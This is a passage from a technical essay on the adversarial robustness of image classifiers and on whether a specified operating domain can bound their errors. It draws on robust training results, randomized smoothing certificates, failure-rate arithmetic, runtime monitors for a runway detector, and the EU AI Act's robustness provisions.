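| CIFAR-10 | max-norm, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | max-norm, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | max-norm, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The most robust model misclassifies about 21 of every 100 ImageNet photographs without any attack. AutoAttack makes it misclassify about 17 more by changing each pixel value by at most four brightness steps.

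The 12-point gap in clean accuracy overstates how much adversarial training lowers it, because the best ordinary model was also trained on far more data. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models, but no clearly better ImageNet result at this budget seems to have appeared elsewhere in 2025 or 2026.

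Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker alters a share $a$ of the inputs, and that an ordinary model with 91% clean accuracy gets all of those wrong. The most robust model is right more often overall if

$$0.788\,(1-a) + 0.621\,a \;>\; 0.91\,(1-a)$$

which requires $a$ to be above about 16%. With a gap in clean accuracy of 8.5 points, the threshold is about 12%. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, and an attacker may pick the moment when an error does most harm. But few carmakers expect anyone to alter one camera frame in eight, so on these figures adversarial training would probably cause more missed signs than it prevented.

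### What more data, larger models and longer reasoning buy

To find out whether robustness is a matter of scale, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For training images of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, while $E$ stays the same. The formula helped the researchers choose better combinations of model size and data, and their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.7%, about 3 points above the previous record.

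The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used a little over $10^{22}$ operations in total, and a better training method could change it completely. Still, it suggests that scaling up the methods of 2024 is impractical even for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes.

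The explanation for the predicted ceiling is that some attacked images no longer fit their original label. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network, and on average they got only about 64% right. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they decided that 727 of the images no longer fitted their label. In 39% of those 727, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

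By the human standard, these 727 images do not count as errors. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The usual assumption that a change within the budget does not alter the correct answer therefore fails for some small images, at least when the attacked network is already robust. Three judges from the same team are too few to give a precise rate.

Model size seems to matter more than the amount of training data for robustness to changes that people can plainly see. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, nearly all trained in the ordinary way, on pictures with coloured masks, shifted colours, artistic styles and similar alterations. The rate at which the alterations caused errors fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4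 points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

Larger models usually have more training data, so the effects of size and data overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted size and data together, the effect of a tenfold increase in data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of a tenfold increase in size stayed at 12.5. The choice of data also mattered. The model with the fewest errors was trained on 142 million selected images, while some models with nearly as few errors were trained on about 155 times as many. The study compared existing models that differ in many ways, and it did not test gradient attacks.

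A model can also spend more computation on each input, for example by writing out its reasoning before it answers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* with three versions of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model. They showed each version 200 photographs with perturbations made for other models and gave it 30 possible answers per photograph.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Unaltered images: direct answer | Unaltered images: with reasoning | Attacked images: direct answer | Attacked images: with reasoning |
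|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Image encoder lightly trained on attacks | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Trained on attacks throughout | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning helped the two robust versions as much on attacked images as on unaltered ones, and it helped the ordinary version only about half as much. An ordinary model with 90 billion parameters gained just half a point on attacked images. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra computation mainly helps models that are already robust. Their table also suggests a more modest conclusion, that reasoning raises accuracy in general but cannot recover information that an attack has destroyed at an earlier stage.

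They also attacked the three versions directly, using a prompt that repeated an instruction contradicting the attacker's aim. Five repetitions raised the average number of attack steps needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust version, but only from 6 to 7 for the ordinary one. This slows an attack but doesn't remove the errors, because an attacker can run more steps. The perturbation budget was also large enough that one successful attack visibly turned a football into a cube, so "cube" was not clearly wrong.

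### Changes outside the training budget

The training formula covers only changes within the chosen budget. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 networks against various attacks and then tested them on other kinds, such as warping, compression patterns, and fog or snow placed to cause errors. A score of 100 roughly matches the best results of networks trained on the attack being tested.

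An ordinary network scored 14 on average against six unfamiliar kinds of change. Training with a max-norm budget of 4/255 raised that average to 42, so some protection carried over. Raising the training budget to 32/255 improved the score against max-norm attacks from 72 to 88, but it lowered the average against the unfamiliar kinds from 42 to 32 and clean accuracy from 84% to 71%.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a later, harsher comparison of 16 defended models under nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing. The test presumably included strong attack settings that few of the models had been trained for.

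The most realistic attacks on the stop-sign recogniser exceed any such budget. A black sticker on a white letter changes a few hundred values by almost the full range, while a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by at most four steps. Training on attacked images also did not help with the unmodified photographs of ImageNet-A. The carmaker could train on pictures of signs with simulated stickers, but this may not protect against stickers in new colours. In fine-tuning experiments by Zimmerli and colleagues, networks trained on pictures with geometric masks could handle masks of new shapes but not of new colours.

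### A proof by majority vote

Every result so far depends on which attacks someone tried. A certificate removes that dependence by proving that no change to an image within a stated distance can alter the model's output. Exact verifiers of the kind used for ACAS Xu struggle with large image networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by certifying a simpler classifier built around the network.

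Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the network $f$ on all of them, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the leading label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, the answer of the smoothed classifier $g$ cannot change within the Euclidean distance

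$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse normal function from the discussion of noise. Take $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, so

$$R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 1.16$$

The proof works because an attacker who moves the image also moves its cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most of the votes must stay the same. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the move. There, a move of length $d$ reduces the leading label's share of the vote from 99% to $\Phi(2.33 - d/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a move of 0.5 reduces the share to 91%, and a move of 1.16 reduces it to half.

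Earlier estimates of the distance to the nearest error had to assume a flat boundary, so they could miss a thin sliver of errors right beside a photograph. Smoothing removes that danger by changing the classifier to take a vote over noisy copies of the photograph. Few of those copies fall in a thin sliver, so its errors are outvoted. The theorem needs no assumption about the network, and the radius it proves is the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

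The guaranteed distance is small. A Euclidean change of 1.16, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, changes each value by about 0.76 of a brightness step. A typical noisy copy is 194 away from the original. Noise that strong makes images hard to classify, so Cohen and colleagues had to train the network on noisy images, and its accuracy on clean images fell. The table gives their ImageNet results for three radii, with the noise level that suited each.

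| Certified radius | Radius as an even change, in brightness steps per value | Correct and certified to that radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 12% | 44% |

The certified figures are not directly comparable with those from RobustBench. An attacker who changes every value by the full ImageNet budget of 4/255 makes a change with a Euclidean length of 6.1, about five times the radius in the worked example. However, the certified figures do not depend on the attacker's skill.

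Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so a certificate is based on a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph, and accepted a 0.1% risk that a given certificate was wrong. The largest radius a sample of this size can certify is about $3.8\sigma$, when all the copies get the same label. An answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and 100 of them took 0.15 seconds. If the vote is too close, the method gives no answer, and an attacker can sometimes cause this.

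### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Suppose the smoothed recogniser misses the sign in the June photograph and finds no sign in 99% of the noisy copies. The formula then gives the wrong answer a certificate with a radius of 1.16, and the recogniser will also miss the sign in every version altered by less than that radius. On a test set, researchers compare the answers with known labels and count only the correct ones, but a moving car has no labels to compare with.

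*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that moves an image outside its certified radius in a way people hardly notice. The altered image gets the wrong label and its own certificate. The original certificate remains true because it never covered the altered image. But anyone who treated a certificate as a sign of a trustworthy answer would be misled.

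The guarantee also covers only a ball around one image, not the specified domain. Making the whole June photograph one brightness step lighter moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.52, which is outside the certified radius of 1.16. The frame from one second later is much farther away. Covering the specification with certified balls is infeasible. Even if photographs of stop signs varied in only 20 independent ways, and ten balls were enough to span each of them, the carmaker would need at least $10^{20}$ certificates.

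Certificates can support an average-case claim. If 37% of a random sample of test photographs are correctly classified with a certified radius of 1, then about 37% of future photographs from the same source will be too. This is an improvement on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can reduce, but it depends just as much on where the test photographs came from.

### Images on which robust models disagree

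Adversarial training and certificates both cover a model's answers close to particular photographs. Two unrelated photographs that differ by a quarter of the brightness range at each value are about 97 apart in Euclidean distance, while a change within the ImageNet budget moves an image by at most 6.1. Robust training doesn't directly teach the model where the label should change between the two photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy confidently accepted a narrower range of images for each class. Even the most robust network accepted a far wider range than people would.

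*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* directly tests whether robust models and people have the same category boundaries. The researchers took four ImageNet classifiers trained against attacks with a budget of 4/255, with robust accuracy ranging from 42% to 62%. They looked for pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed, so that at least one had to be wrong.

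For each picture, the researchers chose two models and two classes, such as lion and race car. A search adjusted 130 numbers that control an image generator until one model gave a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". The generator was trained on ImageNet, which kept the pictures fairly close to real photographs, although some look strange. There were six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of classes. For each combination, the researchers ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures on which the models disagreed most, for a total of 1,008 pictures.

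Sixty people then judged the pictures online, with ten people judging each picture. They chose between the same two classes, without a time limit, and rated their confidence. The majority view of the other nine people predicted a person's choice between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The models targeted by the search predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the models matched their choice only 45% to 55% of the time.

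The two targeted models always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with whichever class a person chooses. Average agreement across the four models therefore has to be 50%, which makes the coin-toss result less dramatic than it sounds. The more informative finding is that no model did better than the others. In the researchers' simulations, a model that matched human judgement would have agreed with people about 86% of the time, and its rivals would have scored much lower.

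Models that the search did not target give a fairer measure. The researchers tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is smaller than the gap for the targeted models, but it shows that the problem extends beyond them. Robust accuracy did not predict which of the 17 agreed most with people.

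The researchers generated and selected the pictures to make robust models disagree, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary photographs. They included no ordinary models for comparison, so the experiment cannot show that adversarial training makes judgement less human. Earlier work by one of the researchers suggests the opposite, since people tended to agree with the robust model on small, simple images designed to make it disagree with an ordinary one.

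The carmaker could use the same search as a test by training two robust recognisers separately, restricting the generator to clear daylight street scenes, and looking for frames on which the recognisers disagree about a stop sign. If people find such a frame easy, at least one recogniser has made an error inside the specification that neither recogniser's robust accuracy would have revealed.

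## Whether a specified input domain gives assurance against errors inside it

A sceptic could argue that the stop-sign recogniser's specification gives no assurance against errors at all:

1. A specification picks out a set of inputs.
2. Assurance rests on tests drawn from that set and on keeping inputs within it.
3. The set contains errors that the tests miss.
4. No condition written in the specification's own terms can exclude those errors.
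5. So the specification does not bound the errors.

It is hard to deny that tests of image models miss errors, because even if $n$ tests all pass, the error rate could still be about $3/n$. Very small networks, such as those in ACAS Xu, are an exception because a proof can cover a whole region of their inputs. The account of assurance and the claim that no condition can exclude the errors are easier to dispute.

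The first step is true but incomplete. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) quotes EASA's definition of an ODD, which covers the "range and distribution" of the operating parameters. A single frame can fall outside the range, for instance by showing fog, but it cannot violate a distribution. If the carmaker expects low sun in 5% of frames and the true share is 20%, only a long run of frames will reveal the mistake. Engineers therefore can't use the distribution to reject single inputs, but they need it to support a claim about how often the model fails.

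### Claiming a failure rate

A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use, sets a limit on the rate of failures rather than ruling them out. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the limits for safety integrity levels, an international scale of required reliability. At the strictest level, a part used only occasionally may fail at most once in 10,000 uses, and a part that runs continuously may fail at most once in 100 million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, 30,000 independent tests without a failure would support the first figure. The second would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

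The stop-sign recogniser works continuously, so the hourly limit applies. If a car passes 20 stop signs per hour, that limit allows one miss in 2 billion approaches, which is 200,000 times stricter than one in 10,000. The carmaker can allow more misses if some don't count as failures, for example because the car can still cross the junction safely.

A strict target for a whole system can still leave a lot of room for errors on single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* works through an example, a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. It processes 12 images on each approach and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability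 $p$, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

If the detector misses the sign in one image out of ten ($p = 0.1$), this comes to about 0.5 in 10,000, well within the target of at most 2 failures in 10,000. The highest acceptable $p$ is about 0.124.

But the 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same place, so the misses are not independent. If the detector got either all 12 images right or all 12 wrong on each approach, the system would fail on 10% of approaches, 500 times as often as the target allows. The paper acknowledges the dependence and says developers may assume independence to set the requirements but must verify the finished component on realistic sequences. That seems right, so a good score on separate images is little evidence about the whole system.

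Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more generally to using failure rates for software. Engineers can measure how often hardware fails because its parts wear out or break at random, whereas software failures are systematic and come from faults in the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find those faults.

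The taxiing paper has an answer to the first part of this. The model always gives the same output for the same input, but the inputs themselves arrive with certain frequencies, and those frequencies determine a failure rate:

$$\Pr[f(x) \neq \Omega(x)] = \sum_{x \in S} P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq \Omega(x)]$$

The last factor is 1 if the model is wrong on $x$ and 0 if it is right. The rate is meaningful even though the model is deterministic, but it depends on both the model and the stream of inputs, so it changes whenever $P$ changes. The worked example also assumes that the system's own image processing introduces no adversarial changes.

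The reply to the sceptic therefore succeeds for accidents. If the carmaker describes the conditions and their frequencies well and tests on a representative sample, it can bound how often the recogniser fails without finding any of the remaining errors.

### When an attacker picks the inputs

An attacker changes $P$. Suppose first that the attacker can submit any input that meets the specification. The highest failure rate they can cause is

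$$\max_{P \text{ on } S}\ \Pr_{x \sim P}[f(x) \neq \Omega(x)] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ contains an error} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

because they can submit the same misclassified input every time. Against this attacker, any claim of a rate below 100% turns into the claim that there are no errors at all. The rarity of the error under normal conditions makes no difference, as with the list of sixes that would turn up by chance less than once in $10^{17}$ samples.

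Real attackers usually have less freedom. Someone who puts stickers on a sign cannot fix the light or the position of the car. Let $q$ be the failure rate without attacks, $a$ the share of approaches on which somebody attacks, and $s$ the attack's success rate. The overall failure rate is

$$(1-a)\,q + a\,s$$

If $q$ is 1 in 10,000 and $s$ is 90%, attacks on one approach in 9,000 would double the error rate. Ordinary testing measures only $q$. The carmaker can estimate $s$ by attacking its own cars, although a better attack may appear later. It cannot measure $a$ by testing, because $a$ depends on what other people decide to do.

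Some rates involving human mischief are still meaningful. Vandals who know nothing about the recogniser deface signs at a fairly steady rate, which the carmaker can measure by photographing signs. Insurers handle burglary in much the same way. But last year's figures are no guide to next year's when $a$ depends on the model. An attacker who finds a sticker that works will use it more, and may publish the design. Every car with the same software is then vulnerable on the same day, whereas random failures would be spread across the fleet and over the years.

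People who want to cause a crash have simpler methods than optimised stickers, so $a$ may well be tiny for stop signs. But that is a judgement about people's motives, for which the specification provides no evidence. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile agents in its surroundings. A failure rate measured under normal conditions is evidence about safety in this sense, but very little evidence about security.

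### Rewriting the conditions

The carmaker might still hope to remove the errors by tightening the specification. Let $c(x)$ be the list of everything the specification mentions about a frame, such as the time of day, the weather and the distance to the sign. The specification permits some values $C$ and forbids the rest:

$$S = \{x : c(x) \in C\}$$

If the recogniser is wrong on $x$ and right on $x'$, and $c(x) = c(x')$, then any choice of $C$ either includes both or excludes both. The two June frames are such a pair, except that the distance changes slightly in the one second between them. The carmaker can separate them only by adding a new item to the list.

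A specified domain can sometimes be drawn to exclude inputs that cause errors, as with dappled shade, but only when those inputs share a feature that the specification can name. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a detailed description of a road scene soon has to cover lighting, colour and texture, and that the possible combinations are practically infinite at the pixel level. They conclude that an operational design domain (ODD) can only be a coarse description. They see its role as guiding data collection, which should then capture the details that nobody specified.

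Attacks are in one respect easier to exclude than accidental errors, because a specification can rule them out by their cause. The carmaker could require that nobody has altered a frame since it left the camera, and enforce this by having the camera attach a cryptographic code to each frame. A short program can check the code without examining the picture. The sceptic's claim that no condition can exclude the errors is therefore false for digital perturbations inside the car, provided the specification may include conditions on where a frame came from.

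Defaced signs are harder to handle with a rule. Excluding them would also exclude harmless ones, and the car would still encounter them all. Unless the car can detect that a sign is defaced, the rule changes who is to blame for a crash but not what the car does. Neither kind of rule helps with the June frame, which nobody has altered.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* suggests including abnormal inputs in the operational design domain (ODD) and setting aside part of the permitted failure rate for them. In conventional aircraft software, engineers treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. The paper applies the same reasoning to learned models, so fragility under abnormal inputs would be a sign of an inadequate ODD. This would at least stop developers from dismissing awkward inputs as outside their responsibility. But developers would also have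 to say how often abnormal inputs occur, which is possible for lens flare but not for attacks.

### The domain a model really has

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, think that trying to perfect the description of a domain is misdirected. People describe a domain in terms of weather, roads and other traffic, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the inputs it handles well need not fall within boundaries drawn in those terms. Engineers shouldn't assume that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are the ones in which a model makes errors. They show a picture of street art on a building that YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled as a bus.

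In their view, a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will "at best" close a few more gaps, possibly at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. The worse danger is false confidence. A team that has carefully listed many conditions and tested the model against each may mistake coverage of its own description for coverage of the domain.

Ryan and McDermid propose keeping the human description for designing the model, then examining the trained model to find its actual domain. Engineers would look for safeguards elsewhere in the system for each gap they found, and retrain the model only if a gap was serious and nothing else could deal with it. Retraining can change the actual domain, which would require updating the safety analysis. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this approach is.

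The position paper is only two pages long, and its examples are thin. Besides the street art, it cites the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. That is weak evidence for a deep mismatch, since a better human list could have included people pushing bicycles. The experiments of Madan and colleagues support the diagnosis better, because the errors they found did not cluster in any region of camera positions. But the same result weakens the case for the remedy. If errors are scattered, interrogating the model produces a growing list of failures but no boundary that engineers could write down or monitor.

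Specifying an input domain is useful even if the model gets some permitted inputs wrong, because the maker has to say which conditions it has assessed. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather, for example, may be unsafe on city streets. Khlaaf, who rejects failure rates for software, wants to extend ODDs from vehicles to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a system with unlimited uses, and that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never aircraft in general.

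### People as the standard

A specification can also state what the model must do, not just which inputs it will receive. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that changes to an image that do not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's. This requirement would cover many of the errors that can still occur when inputs meet a list of specified conditions.

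To turn the idea into a test, Hu and colleagues measured how much change people tolerate. They score the visual change between an original image and an altered one as

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

where VIF is an existing measure of how much visual information survives the alteration. The score is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. About 2,000 people looked at images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The researchers used eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness, and looked for the score at which people's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. People tolerated artificial frost up to a score of 0.84 and random noise up to 0.91, but colour jitter, which shifts the colours at random, only up to 0.48.

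One requirement, called correctness-preservation, is that the model should be at least as accurate on images altered within the tolerated range $t$ as on the originals:

$$\Pr\big[f(x') = \Omega(x') \,\big|\, \Delta_v(x,x') \le t\big] \;\ge\; \Pr\big[f(x) = \Omega(x)\big]$$

One requirement compares a model's average accuracy on original images with its average accuracy on altered copies. In the researchers' own example, ResNet-50 recognises the car in one of three originals and two of six brightened copies. Both accuracies are 33%, so the model passes. The other requirement, prediction-preservation, compares the model's answers with its earlier ones. Within the tolerated range of changes, the model must keep its original label as often as it does under very slight changes. ResNet-50 fails because it keeps its label on all three slightly brightened copies but on only five of all six copies.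 A consistently wrong model would pass this second requirement.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, but some of these failures don't show a real weakness. On ImageNet photographs with random noise, ResNet-50's accuracy in telling cars from other things fell from about 99.5% to 99.1%. The uncertainty in that difference was so large that a model whose accuracy hadn't fallen would also have failed the check. Some other results do show real weaknesses. Changing the contrast of CIFAR-10 images lowered the accuracy of seven models by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

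Because both requirements are averages, a model can satisfy them and still have errors close to every photograph. A worst-case version is easy to write:

$$f(x') = \Omega(x') \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \Delta_v(x, x') \le t$$

A guarantee over the whole specified domain would cover invisible perturbations, whose visual-change score is 0. It might not cover stickers, because the score is suited to changes such as blur and noise. Sampling cannot establish such a guarantee, and certificates cover only small distances from an image, whereas the tolerated changes include heavy frost and noise that go far beyond those distances. Hu and colleagues say that they aimed at typical conditions rather than rare cases, so their method should not be faulted for not finding adversarial examples.

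Human-referenced requirements do change whether an error counts as a violation. If the carmaker's specification lists only conditions, a missed sign in the June frame doesn't violate it. Under the worst-case requirement, the same miss is a violation, and a customer or regulator can cite it as one, but the requirement gives no information about where violations occur.

### When only another model can check a condition

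A condition keeps inputs out only if something checks it. Torens and colleagues built a monitor for a camera system that looks for people on an air taxi's landing pad, and tested it on a drone. The operational design domain permits altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of straight down, and positions inside a marked area. These conditions are simple to check because ordinary instruments measure all of them. For the image itself, the monitor measures brightness, saturation, the amount of disorder and the amount of edges. It can use these measurements to detect a dark or badly blurred image, but not to tell whether a person is partly hidden.

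The carmaker has the same difficulty. Simple instruments can check for daylight and rain, but only something that interprets the picture can check that a sign is fully visible and of the standard pattern. Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. The carmaker would have to train a second model to check the sign. That model needs its own specification, will make errors inside it, and may need a third model to check the specification's conditions. Christensen and colleagues leave learned detectors out of their method for defining an ODD partly because, in a design process built around safety, such a detector "would itself require another ODD".

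Checking this condition is also circular, because the second model has to find a sign before it can check that the sign is fully visible. If it finds a sign that the recogniser missed, it is acting as a second recogniser rather than as a monitor.

Whether the regress matters depends on what the carmaker claims. Let $g$ be the second model. The share of inputs on which the recogniser $f$ is wrong and $g$ lets the error through is

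$$\Pr(f \text{ wrong}) \times \Pr(g \text{ accepts} \mid f \text{ wrong})$$

If $f$ is wrong on 1% of frames and $g$ accepts 5% of those, errors get through on 0.05% of frames. If the two models learned from similar photographs and have similar weaknesses, $g$ might accept 60% of the errors, which would then get through on 0.6% of frames. The carmaker can measure either rate by testing the two models together, without a third model. For a claim about rates, it can therefore end the regress at any point by measuring.

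A claim that no error gets through must ultimately rest on a check that someone can verify completely, such as comparing an altitude reading with a limit. A second learned model $g$ also gives limited protection against an attacker, who can search for an input that $f$ gets wrong and $g$ accepts, as in the adaptive attacks on other defences.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues measured how much monitors help in practice. They trained a small runway detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, reported one in the wrong place, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the correct one. By this fairly strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

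They added three monitors, one after another:

- The ODD monitor compares six numbers for the aircraft's position and attitude with permitted ranges. Roll, for example, must be within 10 degrees of level.
- The out-of-distribution monitor calculates the same four image statistics as the drone system and rejects an image if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor examines values from the last layer of the network before its output. It rejects an image if these fall outside the ranges that went with correct detections in training.

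The ODD monitor correctly rejected 4.6% of all images, on which the model was wrong, and it also rejected 15.9% on which the model was right. The model remained wrong on 15.6% of all images, and the monitor accepted these. That looks like a reduction of almost a quarter, from 20.2%. But the monitor also reduced the number of images in use, and what matters to a pilot is how often an accepted answer is wrong:

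$$\frac{0.156}{1 - 0.046 - 0.159} = \frac{0.156}{0.795} \approx 19.6\%$$

With all three monitors, the share of images that were wrong but accepted fell to 10.5%. The monitors correctly rejected 9.7% of the images, and they also rejected 31.1% that the model had handled correctly, so the error rate among accepted images was

$$\frac{0.105}{1 - 0.097 - 0.311} = \frac{0.105}{0.592} \approx 17.7\%$$

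The last two columns of the table are calculated in the same way.

| Monitors | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
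| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors together reject about half of the errors (48%), but rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41%. The ODD monitor on its own is hardly distinguishable from random rejection. Of the images it rejected, 22.4% were errors, compared with 20.2% of all images, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of 2,212 images. The out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than random, since about 38% of its rejections were errors.

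Not all of the ODD monitor's rejections of correct answers should count as false alarms. An aircraft that is rolling too steeply is outside the specification, so the system should reject its images even when the model is right. The 19.6% figure is the one that bears on the sceptic's argument, because these images met every condition that the monitor could check and the model still got them wrong at nearly its overall rate. Position and attitude did not separate the images that the model could handle from those it could not, as Ryan and McDermid would have predicted.

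In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with fog, blur, noise and changes of brightness, but left the position and attitude data unchanged. The written ODD required clear daylight and no fog, but the ODD monitor could not detect any of these changes because the data set did not record the weather. The out-of-distribution monitor often did very well. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected every image. It did badly with medium frosted blur, under which the model was wrong on 38.6% of images. The monitor rejected about a fifth of the images, disproportionately ones the model had got right, so the error rate among the accepted images rose to about 41%.

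These results come from one small model and three deliberately simple monitors, and the ODD monitor checked only position and attitude, not the rest of the written conditions. The model was wrong a fifth of the time, which is too often for a runway detector in real use, and monitors might separate right from wrong answers better for a more accurate model. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

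They also ran no adversarial attacks. A faint perturbation would leave the aircraft's position and attitude unchanged and barely alter the four image statistics, so only the monitor that examines the network's internal values would have much chance of detecting it. Dario and colleagues suggest that such monitors can detect errors caused by attacks, but the experiment provides no evidence for or against this.

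Monitors weaken the sceptic's argument only a little. They can enforce conditions that instruments measure and can reject grossly abnormal images. But in the one experiment that measured all three kinds together, the checks that did not involve the model did not flag most of the errors inside the specified domain.

### What the law and the standards require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act deals with accidental errors and attacks separately. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which would presumably include natural adversarial examples. A separate paragraph, on attempts by unauthorised people to exploit a system's weaknesses, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.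 The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget, but makers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and calls for the technical standards to bring the legal terms closer to those of machine-learning research.

Those standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. Partly because of the delay, the EU postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

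Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to the carmaker. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by certain listed EU laws, including those on motor vehicle approval. Article 15 is not one of those articles. Any duty on carmakers to make their systems resist adversarial examples would have to come through vehicle law.

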